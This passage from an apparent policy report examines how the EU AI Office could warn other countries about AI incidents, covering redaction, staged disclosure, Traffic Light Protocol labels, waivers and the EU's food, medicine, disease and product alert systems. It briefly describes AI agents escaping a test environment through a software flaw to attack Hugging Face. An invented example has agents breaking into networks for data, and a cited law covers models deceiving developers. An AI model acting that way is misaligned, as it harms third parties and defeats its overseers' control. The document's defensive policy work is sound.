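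Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that sharing also creates risks. The most serious is probably that a security flaw leaks before anyone has repaired it. A detailed report on the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July would have been valuable to criminals, and each additional copy would have given them another place to look for it. For this reason, Thurnherr and colleagues favour regular sharing of incidents between the AI Office and the British institute but would handle highly sensitive ones separately, such as a cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Some of the most important incidents of 2026 were of that kind, so a cautious arrangement might exclude the cases that made governments want to share information.

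The recipient could also pass the information on. An American agency might share it with law enforcement or intelligence services, Congress might demand it, and a journalist might request it under freedom of information law, though that law exempts trade secrets. An intelligence service might prefer to exploit a flaw rather than help fix it. An arrangement could forbid onward disclosure without the AI Office's consent, but the AI Office would struggle to detect violations.

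Developers may write shorter root cause analyses if they expect American prosecutors or plaintiffs' lawyers to read them, which would hurt the AI Office as well. The EU could limit the damage by sharing only the facts that others need to protect themselves, such as the model, the fault and the fix, and withholding the analysis of who was to blame. This would provide most of the benefit that Arnold and Llerena describe, at considerably lower risk.

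### A decision sequence for an urgent alert

An AI Office official who wants to warn a third country could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide what the recipient needs in order to act.** In the Uruguayan case, this is the name of the model, the kind of text that triggers the fault, and the remedy.
2. **Check for problems that a company's consent cannot solve.** Leave out personal data and anything that would endanger security or an investigation. Don't send classified information unless a security agreement and the authority that classified it allow this. If the information came from a national authority and concerns a police, border or asylum system, check whether Article 78(3) requires consultation.
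3. **Write a version without confidential information.** If the recipient could do something useful with it, send it immediately. This doesn't require an arrangement.
4. **Ask for consent to share the rest.** Contact the developer and any other company whose secrets are involved, and give them hours, not weeks, to reply. If they agree, send the fuller version.
5. **If they refuse, look for a confidentiality arrangement.** If one exists and the recipient is a regulatory authority, send what is necessary, provided that no trade agreement prevents it.
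6. **If there is no arrangement and people are in danger, consider Article 78(4).** Ask the Commission's lawyers whether the AI Office has a right to issue the warning. If they think so, send only what the recipient needs to prevent harm, and record the reasons in case the developer sues.
7. **If there is no arrangement and no immediate danger, don't send the confidential details.** Ask the developer to warn its own customers in that country, and propose negotiations on an arrangement before the next incident.

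## How to word and mark an alert so that secrets stay protected

An alert without confidential information can go to any country immediately, but it is worth sending only if somebody can act on it. Cybersecurity teams and competition authorities have shared sensitive information across borders for years, and the AI Office could borrow their techniques of removing details, releasing them in stages, marking how widely recipients may share them, and asking the company to waive confidentiality.

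An invented incident shows how these work. In early May, a provider is using AI agents to collect chemistry data for its own drug-discovery project. Some of the data is private, so the agents break into the networks of eleven organisations in six countries to get it. They enter through a flaw in Ferrygate, a fictional gateway that lets employees log in to their company's network from home. Ferrygate's maker has not yet fixed the flaw. On 6 May, the provider notices the break-ins, stops the agents and tells the maker. It reports to the AI Office on 10 May, within the Code's five-day limit. The maker expects to release a fix on 20 May, so for ten days the AI Office knows about a flaw that Ferrygate's customers can't fully protect themselves against.

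### What a recipient can act on

The recipient of an alert needs to know what to look for, which products have the fault and what to switch off. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) shows how little information this requires. It concerns Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores components programmers use to build software. The advisory lists the versions that need an update, mentions reports that attackers are already using the flaw, and encourages users to install the updates. It doesn't explain how the attack works, and it contains nothing that JFrog would call a trade secret.

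Most of a provider's secrets, such as how it trained its model or how its filters work, concern why the model misbehaved, and a hospital with a Ferrygate gateway doesn't need that information.

Whether the recipient needs the model's name depends on the incident. In the chlorine case, the water companies used the faulty model themselves, so its name was probably the most useful fact in the report. In the Ferrygate case, the eleven organisations may never have used the provider's model, and its name would not help anyone secure a gateway, so the AI Office can leave the name out with little loss.

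An alert can also say too little. Readers of a vague warning can't judge how serious the danger is or whether it concerns them, and many will do nothing. When OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Two days later, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency.

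### Removing details

The simplest technique is to delete what must stay secret. When companies publish summaries of their safety documents, Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets them remove sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine safety or security measures. The AI Office could apply the same test to an alert.

An alert can often replace a dangerous detail with a more general one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another Artifactory flaw by its type and effect. Artifactory did not check certain web addresses properly, so an attacker could "under certain conditions" use it to send unauthorised requests and perhaps reach internal services. Defenders can judge how urgent the problem is from this description. Attackers learn roughly where to look, but they would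 still have to work out the conditions.

Even after redaction, the remaining words in an alert may reveal who was responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity. The AI Office always knows which company sent a report, so it can offer at most confidentiality, which is hard to maintain when few companies build general-purpose AI models.

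Suppose ten providers are equally likely to have built the agents. A random guess is right 10% of the time. If the warning mentions drug discovery and only two of the ten have a drug-discovery project, a guess between those two is right 50% of the time. Details that are harmless on their own can also identify a provider when combined. Four of the ten might have European data centres and three might sell to hospitals, but perhaps only one does both.

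Readers rarely start out thinking that every company is equally likely to be responsible. If one of the two drug-discovery companies has had several publicised incidents, readers might already give it a 40% chance of being responsible, and the other company 5%. Once they learn about the drug-discovery project, the first company's probability rises to 40/45, or about 89%. If the second company was responsible, most readers would blame the wrong one.

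A credit line or link can also reveal which company was involved. According to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, at least three of the public entries on Artifactory flaws from 27 July credit OpenAI researchers with reporting them. The Dutch Nationaal Cyber Security Centrum's advisory, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), links to OpenAI's page about the Hugging Face attack. This did no harm because OpenAI had already admitted its role, but a similar line in the Ferrygate warning would identify the company despite all the other deletions.

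Before publishing an alert, the AI Office could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the report to spend an hour trying to identify the provider. If the colleague succeeds, the Office can generalize or remove the revealing detail. It could also wait and publish several incidents together, but that would be too slow for a warning about an unpatched security hole.

### Releasing information in stages

An alert about an unpatched flaw may teach criminals to exploit it. To avoid this, security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and the public learns about the flaw once the maker has a fix available. A deadline keeps the maker from delaying forever. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

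The July incident followed roughly this order. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet from their test environment. OpenAI told JFrog, which released a fix. JFrog could protect its cloud customers directly because it runs the software for them, but it had to ask customers with their own installations to upgrade. Entries listing the affected and fixed versions appeared on 27 July, though neither company has confirmed that they describe the flaws the agents used. Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* that OpenAI had publicly explained the flaw's role by 29 July, about two weeks after Hugging Face's first announcement. According to it-daily, JFrog still had not disclosed what access an attacker would need.

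Faults in AI models divide in a similar way. If customers use a model through the provider's servers, the provider can install a new filter for everyone at once, and the AI Office can then describe the fault fairly freely. If customers have downloaded the weights, the provider can't update their copies. Publishing the exact sentence that misleads the model would then be riskier, since anyone could paste it into an invoice.

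The Ferrygate case is harder because the flaw has no fix yet. Customers can still reduce the danger by blocking administrator logins from the internet, which is how the agents got in. More of them would do so if the AI Office named the product, but so would more criminals go looking for it. Invented figures show what the decision depends on. Suppose a thousand organisations use Ferrygate:

- **The AI Office names Ferrygate on 11 May.** Of the thousand, 700 block the logins and 300 do nothing. Criminals now know where to look and break into 30% of the open gateways before the fix arrives, which makes 90 break-ins.
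- **It publishes only general advice.** Just 100 organisations act, but criminals find only 5% of the other 900 gateways, which makes 45 break-ins.

General advice is better on these figures. But if criminals already knew about the flaw and would break into 20% of the open gateways anyway, general advice would lead to 180 break-ins, and naming Ferrygate would be much better. The AI Office should ask the provider and Ferrygate's maker whether anyone else is using the flaw. In this example, neither has seen any sign of it.

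A strict seven-day deadline would make the flaw public on 13 May, a week before the fix. It is debatable whether the deadline should apply, since the only known attackers were agents that the provider has since stopped. The AI Office could reasonably wait until 20 May, as long as it names the product earlier if attacks begin.

With staged release, each early recipient could leak the alert, and anyone who has to wait is in more danger in the meantime. If the early recipients were always the same few wealthy governments, everyone else would always have to wait.

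### The Traffic Light Protocol

Early recipients need to know whom they may tell. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which has four labels that limit how far recipients may share information. One of the labels has a stricter variant. FIRST (2022), an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the Ferrygate case |
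|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A victim's name, given by phone to one official in its country |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The name Ferrygate, before the fix |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The network addresses the agents used |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Advice on searching old login records |
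| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public warning |

For a national cybersecurity team, "clients" include the organisations it serves, so a team in Uruguay could forward a TLP:AMBER alert to water companies that need it. However, the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, limits CISA's clients to organisations that have a legal agreement with it. An alert with the same label may therefore reach many companies in one country and few in another.

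The guide also lets government cybersecurity staff share TLP:AMBER information with national security agencies that need to know it. An AI Office official who fears that an intelligence service would exploit the Ferrygate flaw should choose TLP:AMBER+STRICT or add an explicit restriction. Recipients may still use TLP:AMBER+STRICT information to protect others without passing it on. For example, a national team could search the internet for Ferrygate gateways and phone their owners with general advice, without explaining why it called them before others.

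Two of the default rules could cause problems for an AI regulator. If the sender of a TLP:GREEN message doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means cybersecurity professionals, which would leave out most engineers at a water company. And if someone gives no label in a conversation, CISA advises listeners to assume TLP:CLEAR, so an official who shares a secret by phone must state the label first.

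TLP labels are widely understood. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) gave American agencies guidance on them, and Bangladesh's government response team has posted the standard on its website. But the labels are not legally binding and do not override freedom of information laws. An honest recipient can see from a TLP:RED label what the sender wants, but the label can't replace the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 requires or stop a court from ordering disclosure.

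### Asking the provider for a waiver

Competition authorities face a similar problem when several countries review the same merger, because each authority holds confidential documents that the others would like to discuss. The International Competition Network's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019) divides the information into three groups. Authorities can share public information freely. They can often share "agency non-public" information, such as the timing of an investigation or their staff's views, if the recipient keeps it confidential. To share business secrets, they normally need the company's permission, known as a waiver.

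The American version, the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality*, is a two-page letter in which the company names the investigation and the foreign authorities that may receive its information. The company also accepts that those authorities will protect the information under their own laws. The waiver covers nothing else. In their answers to common questions, the two agencies (2015) add that signing is voluntary, that a refusal does not prejudice the outcome, and that a waiver is most valuable early in an investigation.

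Confidentiality waivers are routine in merger cases. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority typically asks for one when other countries are investigating the same merger, according to its *Confidentiality waiver template* (2020). A European Commission collection of merger rules (2021) also includes a model waiver, so the AI Office could get advice from colleagues within the Commission.

A waiver from the provider could make up for a missing confidentiality arrangement, but it would cover only the provider's own secrets. Ferrygate's maker and the eleven victims would have to sign their own waivers.

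Providers also have less reason to sign a waiver than merging companies, which want several authorities to approve the same deal quickly and without conflicting conditions. A provider whose agents have broken into a foreign hospital may gain little except fewer repeated questions, and it may fear a lawsuit in that country. It would be more likely to sign if the waiver covered only the facts that others need to protect themselves. The International Competition Network's *Appendix C. ICN Model Waiver Form* provides wording for a full waiver but allows narrower ones.

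Negotiating a waiver after an attack would waste time. The AI Office could agree on the wording with each provider in advance, leaving blanks for the incident and the countries. The provider would still be free to refuse, but its lawyers could decide in hours.

### The Ferrygate report, field by field

The AI Office can now sort the report. The provider has filled in all nine items the Code requires. "Nobody yet" means nobody beyond those who already have the information, such as Ferrygate's maker.

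| Item in the report | Everyone | Regulators with an arrangement | Nobody yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Early May | The exact hours | – |
| Harm and victims | Agents copied files from several organisations | The number of victims in each country, and the names of those in the regulator's own | Victims' names in other countries |
| Chain of events | Agents entered through remote-access gateways | The name Ferrygate and the date of the fix | The command that exploits the flaw |
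| Model | – | The model's name | – |
| Evidence | An account name that the agents left behind | The network addresses they used | The agents' full activity records |
| Provider's response | These agents are no longer active | The provider has limited its other agents' internet access | The design of its new monitoring |
| Recommended action | Block administrator logins from the internet | Find local Ferrygate users and call them | – |
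| Root cause | – | The agents had broader permissions than intended | The full analysis, including training details |
| Related patterns | – | Two failed attempts in April | Records of those attempts |

The account name lets an organisation find out in minutes whether the agents got in, and it doesn't help anyone repeat the attack. The network addresses would also help organisations check, but some belong to the provider's data centre and would identify the provider, so the AI Office sends the addresses only to regulators.

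The name Ferrygate is in the middle column because of the danger to its users. It is not the provider's trade secret, because Ferrygate is another company's product. The AI Office labels this version TLP:AMBER+STRICT and adds that the regulator may share it with the national cybersecurity team. Without that permission, the regulator would have to withhold the name from that team, which is best able to use it.

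The drug-discovery project is part of the chain of events, but it appears in neither version because no recipient needs it.

The public warning could read:

> **TLP:CLEAR – Warning 1, 11 May.** This is early information and may change. In early May, AI agents entered several organisations' networks through remote-access gateways and copied files. These agents are no longer active, but others could use the same method. If your organisation's gateway accepts administrator logins from the internet, look for an administrator account called "sync-helper-07", or any other that your staff did not create. Then switch off administrator logins from the internet. Staff can keep working from home. If you find such an account, disconnect the gateway, keep the gateway's records and call your national cybersecurity team. We will publish the next update on 20 May, or earlier if attacks begin.

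The advice about administrator logins hints at where the flaw is, but only slightly, because many gateways have such a login page and criminals have attacked them for years. The words "AI agents" narrow the possible providers to ten. The AI Office could hide the provider better by writing "intruders" instead and letting a cybersecurity agency publish the warning, but people might then feel deceived when the truth came out.

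The AI Office should publish a second warning on 20 May, as soon as the maker releases the fix, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. The warning should name Ferrygate and the version containing the fix. The command that exploits the flaw can stay secret for several more weeks while customers update.

Neither warning explains why the agents broke in, and early explanations are often wrong. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That new explanation would not have required an administrator who had updated Artifactory in July to do anything differently.

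## How EU alert systems for food, medicines, disease and products reach other countries

If a Portuguese factory sold contaminated baby milk to Uruguay, the European Commission would have to inform the Uruguayan government, but it has no such duty when the danger comes from an AI model. The EU has run alert systems for food, medicines, infectious disease and consumer products for decades, and all four routinely send information abroad. They differ considerably in their methods and in their relevance to the AI Office.

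### Food: a duty to tell the countries that bought it

The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) connects national food authorities with the Commission. According to the European Commission's *About the notifications*, a case usually begins with an official inspection or a company's own tests. A food company that has reason to believe it has sold harmful food must tell its national authority immediately. The authority then sends what EU law calls a notification, which counts as an alert in this report.

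Article 50 of the EU's general food law (EUR-Lex, 2021) requires an authority to notify when it restricts or recalls a food because of a health risk that requires rapid action, when it agrees on such a step with the industry, or when a border post rejects a consignment on health grounds.

The detailed rules of 2019, also on EUR-Lex, set deadlines for the authorities as well. A national contact point must send an alert within 48 hours of learning of a serious risk. The Commission must then check the alert and forward it to the whole network within 24 hours. Missing information does not justify a delay. Every national contact point must have an officer on duty at all times. Outside office hours, the sender must also phone the Commission, which phones the countries concerned. The AI Act contains no comparable rules for the AI Office.

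Under Article 50(4), if a food in the system has gone to a country outside the EU (a third country), the Commission "shall provide the latter with the appropriate information". The 2019 rules require it to do so without undue delay and extend the duty to the country the food came from. If the case involves only fraud or a breach of the rules, with no health risk, the Commission may, but need not, inform the third country. The Commission generally knows whom to contact because the authorities report where the product went.

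A third country can also join RASFF by agreement if it shares its own information and protects confidentiality as well as the EU does. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part through the European Economic Area. Others can apply for partial access, which mainly requires a contact point and the ability to help when asked. Under the European Commission's *Downstream Distribution of iRASFF Notifications* (2022), those with partial access see a subset of the notifications and any follow-ups and documents the Commission has released to them.

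The food law's confidentiality rules are almost the reverse of those in Article 78 of the AI Act. Article 52 of the food law gives the public a general right to know which product is dangerous, what the risk is and what the authorities have done. Officials must keep professional secrets in justified cases, unless people need the information to protect their health, and secrecy does not stop authorities from informing each other. In practice, authorities can disclose less. Whitworth (2026), in *Spanish authorities urged to share Salmonella outbreak details*, describes an outbreak linked to eggs in which the public had not learned the brands, the quantities recalled or where the eggs might have gone.

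### The global food network and the baby milk recall

RASFF alerts reach most of the world through the International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN), which the World Health Organization (WHO) runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Participation is voluntary, but a 2019 Commission decision on food crises requires the EU to use INFOSAN when a hazard affects trade with third countries. The network had 857 registered national contacts in 2024, up from 215 in 2013, and it handled almost 450 incidents over two years (Whitworth, 2026, *Number of incidents reported to global food safety network has increased sharply*).

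In the last quarter of 2023, 41% of INFOSAN's incidents came through RASFF, the EU's food alert system, and 40% came directly from INFOSAN's national members, according to WHO's *INFOSAN Quarterly Summary, 2023 #4*. The rest came through other WHO channels. The EU's share may be high because it finds and records more problems than others do, not because its food is worse.

Other countries also send information back. In November 2023, the American contact point told INFOSAN about people who had fallen ill after eating applesauce with cinnamon from Ecuador. According to FAO's *International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN)*, the network also helps countries build their capacity to manage emergencies. This matters because an authority that can't trace or recall a product can do little with an alert.

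A recent infant formula recall has similarities to an AI incident. In late November 2025, Nestlé found traces of cereulide, a bacterial toxin, in formula at a Dutch factory. It stopped production and notified the Dutch authorities and the Commission on 10 December. In January, investigators traced the toxin to a Chinese supplier's oil, which several manufacturers used as an ingredient. The recalls affected more than 60 countries, and the Commission coordinated with INFOSAN's secretariat. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) describes the case.

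A faulty ingredient used in many brands of baby milk resembles a faulty AI model used in many companies' software. Each manufacturer could see only its own contaminated batches. Authorities and companies found the common supplier by combining their information, but this took several weeks. The Commission, judging its own work, calls the case a success for RASFF, and no severe illnesses were confirmed. The Chinese authorities never officially confirmed how the contamination happened, so the information the EU received back was incomplete.

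The alert system handles more notifications than AI reporting is likely to handle soon. The Commission counted 10,490 notifications in 2025 across RASFF and related networks for matters such as fraud and animal welfare. FreshPlaza's *Fresh produce and nuts lead EU food safety alerts in 2024* gives 5,250 RASFF notifications for 2024. Adding the 2% growth reported by the Commission puts RASFF's 2025 total at about 5,350.

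### Medicines: copies of the reports themselves

EudraVigilance is the EU's database of suspected side effects of medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs it, and drug companies, national authorities and clinical trial sponsors report to it. A suspicion that a medicine caused harm is enough to trigger a report, even without proof. Companies have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report others.

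The EU medicines system passes on the reports themselves as well as alerts based on them. Article 28c of the regulation that governs the European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires it to send WHO all reports of suspected side effects that occur in the EU. The agency forwarded 658,743 reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). They go to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains VigiBase, WHO's global database of tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries. Analysts search it for medicines and reactions that appear together more often than expected by chance, and national authorities can search it too.

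The EU mainly withholds personal data from other countries. In 2025, after an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, the EMA published guidance on which details senders must mask or omit. Foreign medicines regulators can get a defined level of access to EudraVigilance, while the public sees mostly aggregated data on a website.

Far more information about the safety of medicines enters the EU than leaves it. About 64% of the reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) processed in 2025, or 1,123,683, concerned reactions outside the European Economic Area. The EMA receives these reports largely because EU law requires companies to report serious suspected reactions to their medicines anywhere in the world, so the EU doesn't depend on foreign regulators to learn about patients abroad.

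These reports lead to fairly few decisions. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential safety signals in 2025. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals and recommended new information for doctors and patients for 26 of them. This method suits a rare side effect that emerges over months, but it would be too slow for a contaminated batch that is already killing people. For urgent or confidential matters, the EMA has confidentiality arrangements with regulators in several countries, including the US, Canada and Japan, and its staff regularly discuss drug safety with them. These arrangements are probably the best working precedent for those that Article 78(5) of the AI Act requires.

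### Disease: each member state notifies WHO

The Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) is a closed platform on which EU health authorities warn each other and the Commission about outbreaks and other serious threats to health. An authority must post an alert within 24 hours of learning of a threat that meets three conditions: it is unusual, severe, fast-growing or more than the country can handle; it affects or could affect more than one member state; and it needs or is likely to need a coordinated response.

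EWRS alerts do not automatically leave the EU. Instead, the member states have their own obligations under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country in the world. The EU itself is not a party. When a country detects a potentially serious event, it has 48 hours to assess it by means of four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
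- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. An EU member state must post an alert on the EWRS before or at the same time as it notifies WHO, so that other member states don't first learn of the event from WHO.

The treaty also lets WHO act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, when a government stays silent. WHO may ask the government to verify these reports, and the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

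Patients' personal data goes only to the states that need it, for example to trace people who sat near an infected passenger. WHO must also treat a country's notification as confidential at first, and can pass it to all other states only in certain circumstances, such as when the disease has already spread across borders. In return, EU countries receive WHO's notices about outbreaks elsewhere. A non-member can sometimes see the EU's own alerts. The EU's trade agreement with the UK allows the EU to give the UK temporary access to the EWRS for a particular threat.

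Reporting a disease threat can harm a country even when a treaty requires the report. In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days the EU and many other countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. A government that remembers this might hesitate to report the next threat.

### Products: a public website and a few arrangements

Safety Gate covers dangerous consumer goods other than food and medicines, such as toys, chargers and cosmetics. It carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since it began in 2003, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). Companies must report dangerous products to the authorities, who also find many themselves. A national contact point checks that each alert is complete before the Commission validates it, according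 to a Commission regulation on EUR-Lex.

A member state must send a Safety Gate alert without delay once somebody has taken a corrective measure against the product, such as a recall. Deciding whether to act may take months of testing, so Safety Gate is slower than the food system in this respect, but its alerts tend to rest on firmer evidence.

Safety Gate has no treaty or global body behind it. Most of its international reach comes from a public website that shows the product, its brand, the danger and the measure taken. Officials outside the EU can read the website as easily as those inside it. The authorities withhold trade secrets and much of the supporting paperwork.

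Article 40 of the EU's product safety regulation lets the Commission exchange information with third countries on the basis of reciprocity and equivalent confidentiality. Under a 2018 arrangement that builds on their trade agreement, the EU and Canada exchange information between Safety Gate and Canada's own incident database, so the EU can learn of hazards it hasn't yet seen. Under a 2006 arrangement with China, the Commission tells the Chinese authorities about dangerous products made there. The authorities investigate the manufacturers and report back, and they can act against a hazard at its source.

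### Spanish cucumbers, 2011

In May 2011, a dangerous strain of *E. coli* began making people in northern Germany seriously ill. On 26 May, Hamburg's health authorities announced that they had found harmful *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain, and Germany sent an alert through RASFF. Shops across Europe took Spanish vegetables off their shelves. Tests then showed that the strain on the cucumbers was different from the one in the patients, and the Commission lifted the warning on 1 June.

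On 10 June, the German authorities identified the actual source as sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony. On 5 July, 40 days after the cucumber alert, the European Food Safety Authority traced the sprouts to fenugreek seeds from Egypt. Nearly 4,000 people fell ill and more than 50 died.

The mistaken alert lasted only six days, but Spanish exporters put their losses at €200 million a week. On 2 June, the day after the Commission lifted the warning, Russia banned fresh vegetables from the whole EU and kept the ban in place for weeks. The EU later paid growers in many member states about €227 million in compensation. Correcting an alert evidently doesn't undo its effects, particularly when foreign governments have their own reasons for caution or protectionism.

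Germany's decision to warn people was still defensible. The cucumbers did carry harmful bacteria, and if they had been the source of the outbreak, people could have died while officials waited for the strain test. The mistake was to present them as the cause before anyone had compared the strains. An alert that said the cucumbers were contaminated, but that their link to the outbreak was unconfirmed, would have given shops the same reason to remove those batches and perhaps less reason to remove every Spanish vegetable.

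RASFF's checks would probably not catch such an error today. Under the 2019 rules, the Commission verifies that an alert is complete, legible and within the system's scope, but it does not repeat the laboratory work. Any member can ask the Commission to withdraw an alert that appears unfounded, but the country that sent it must agree, so Spain would have needed Germany's consent.

The AI Office faces this risk too. Suppose it had issued a worldwide warning that one company's model caused the chlorine overdose in Portugal, and the fault was later found in the software of the firm that built the dosing agent. By then, customers in dozens of countries might have switched to a competitor. The company would also need a way to request a correction; under RASFF, only authorities can do this.

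### Contaminated eggs, 2017

In the fipronil case, by contrast, the alert came too late. Fipronil is an insecticide that EU law forbids on animals kept for food. A Dutch cleaning company had used it against mites in poultry houses, and it got into the eggs. In November 2016, the Dutch food authority received an anonymous tip about its use. On 2 June 2017, the Belgian authority learned from a company that a test had found fipronil in eggs. Belgium did not send an alert through RASFF until 20 July, 48 days later. The deadline was already 48 hours after a serious risk was reported.

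By September, affected eggs or egg products had reached about 45 countries, some as far away as Hong Kong. Authorities blocked well over a hundred Dutch farms, and farmers destroyed millions of eggs. The health risk was low and no illnesses came to light, so the delay mainly caused financial losses and damaged public trust. Seven weeks of continued sales could have been a disaster with a more poisonous substance.

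Belgium was slow partly because it treated the matter as suspected fraud, and its officials cited a criminal investigation to explain their silence. EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers* describes a separate EU network for such cases, in which authorities worked bilaterally to confirm a suspicion. That network was not designed to warn everyone, and the Commission's duty to inform third countries starts with an alert in RASFF. The Commission could therefore hardly warn an importer in Hong Kong about the eggs before Belgium had reported them.

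With AI too, how someone first classifies an event may matter more than the official deadline. OpenAI, for example, recently handled the German-language wiki as misalignment, not as a security incident. The AI Office could also make Belgium's mistake of holding back a warning to protect an investigation. Article 78 protects the Office's investigations, and an official preparing a fine might see an early warning as a threat to the case. But the warning seldom needs to reveal the evidence. Belgium could have said that certain eggs contained fipronil without saying whom the prosecutors suspected.

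After the scandal, the EU moved food alerts and fraud notifications onto one online platform. Each country now has a single contact point for both food alerts and requests for assistance. The officials who handle fraud must pass on any information about health risks without undue delay.

### The systems compared

| | Food (RASFF) | Medicines (EudraVigilance) | Disease (EWRS) | Products (Safety Gate) |
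|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies and inspectors, through national authorities | Companies, trial sponsors and national authorities | National health authorities | Companies and inspectors, through national authorities |
| Trigger | Serious risk that may need rapid action elsewhere | Suspected side effect | Unusual or severe threat that may cross borders | Measure against a dangerous product |
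| Speed | 48 hours, then 24 for the Commission | 15 days if serious, otherwise 90 | 24 hours | Without delay after the measure |
| Way out of the EU | Duty to inform affected countries; INFOSAN | Duty to supply WHO | Member states' own duty to notify WHO | Public website; arrangements with Canada, China and others |
| Mainly withheld | Professional secrets | Personal data | Personal data; the platform is closed to the public | Trade secrets and supporting documents |
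| What comes back | Incidents from INFOSAN members | Companies' reports from abroad; VigiBase data | WHO notices | Canadian incident data; Chinese investigations |
| Global basis | Voluntary UN network | WHO programme | Treaty | None |

### What carries over to AI

The food system's working practices would be the easiest to adopt. The AI Office could set itself a deadline for forwarding alerts, keep someone on call, and send incomplete information instead of waiting for a full report. RASFF also has a "news notification" category for information that is unverified or comes from an informal source. A similar label would suit AI incidents because their causes are often in dispute. It could have been applied to the independent researchers' findings about RubyGems, which OpenAI partly contested.

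Article 50(4) of the food law is harder to copy. It requires the Commission to inform the countries that received a product, so somebody has to know where the product went. Food companies must record their suppliers and business customers, but a model's provider often can't trace the model that far, and the most popular models have reached nearly every country.

Alerting other countries may be simpler for the AI Office than for RASFF, which has to be selective because no country wants thousands of alerts a year about food it never imported. The AI Office will probably receive far fewer serious incident reports, from a small number of companies, so it could send a short warning to every willing government without overwhelming anyone. VigiBase's statistical methods wouldn't work with so few reports, because they need very large numbers of similar cases. But AI regulators could borrow the common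 report format used for medicines, and the explicit rule that companies must report harm wherever it occurs.

A more serious difference is that an AI model can vary over time and between customers, while a batch of food or medicine is the same wherever it is sold. A tin of baby milk has a batch number, and its contents are the same in Lisbon as in Montevideo. AI providers can change a model on their servers overnight, and its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and permissions that each customer gives it. An alert would have to specify the version, the dates and how the customer was using the model. Even then, some recipients could not tell whether it applied to them.

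A mistake about an AI incident would also be harder to correct. Independent laboratories cleared the Spanish cucumbers within a week because they could compare two strains of bacteria. The evidence about an AI incident is mostly in the provider's logs, and a foreign regulator may be unable to reproduce the fault. A false accusation or a false denial could last much longer than six days, so the AI Office should quickly describe what happened and what users can do, but be slower than a food authority to say who or what was to blame.

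The food law's presumption that the public should know the product and the risk is a good starting point for only some AI alerts. An alert about an unpatched flaw, as in the Ferrygate example, can help attackers. A warning about *Salmonella* in eggs doesn't carry this risk, because nobody can use it to contaminate more eggs.

The lack of a global body for AI is a handicap, but the four systems suggest that it matters less for sending warnings than for receiving them. Safety Gate reaches foreign regulators with little more than a website, and INFOSAN has no power to make anyone take part. Neither needed a treaty to begin. A treaty adds an obligation on other countries to report problems, and a body that can question them when they don't. Without one, the AI Office can still tell Uruguay about a fault discovered in Portugal, but nothing obliges Uruguay, the United States or China to send warnings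 in return. The EU asks for reciprocity from countries that want to join RASFF, but its duty under food law to inform importing countries doesn't depend on getting information back.

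## Whether differing regional rules fragment global alerting

Neither the United States nor China owes the EU a warning about an AI incident, but companies in both countries must report some incidents to authorities at home. Those rules differ from the EU's in what companies must report, how fast and to whom. The differences are a problem for global alerting if they leave one government unaware of a danger that another knows about.

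### Reporting rules outside the EU

California passed the first American law on the subject. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
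- A catastrophe happens, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an unsupervised AI cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

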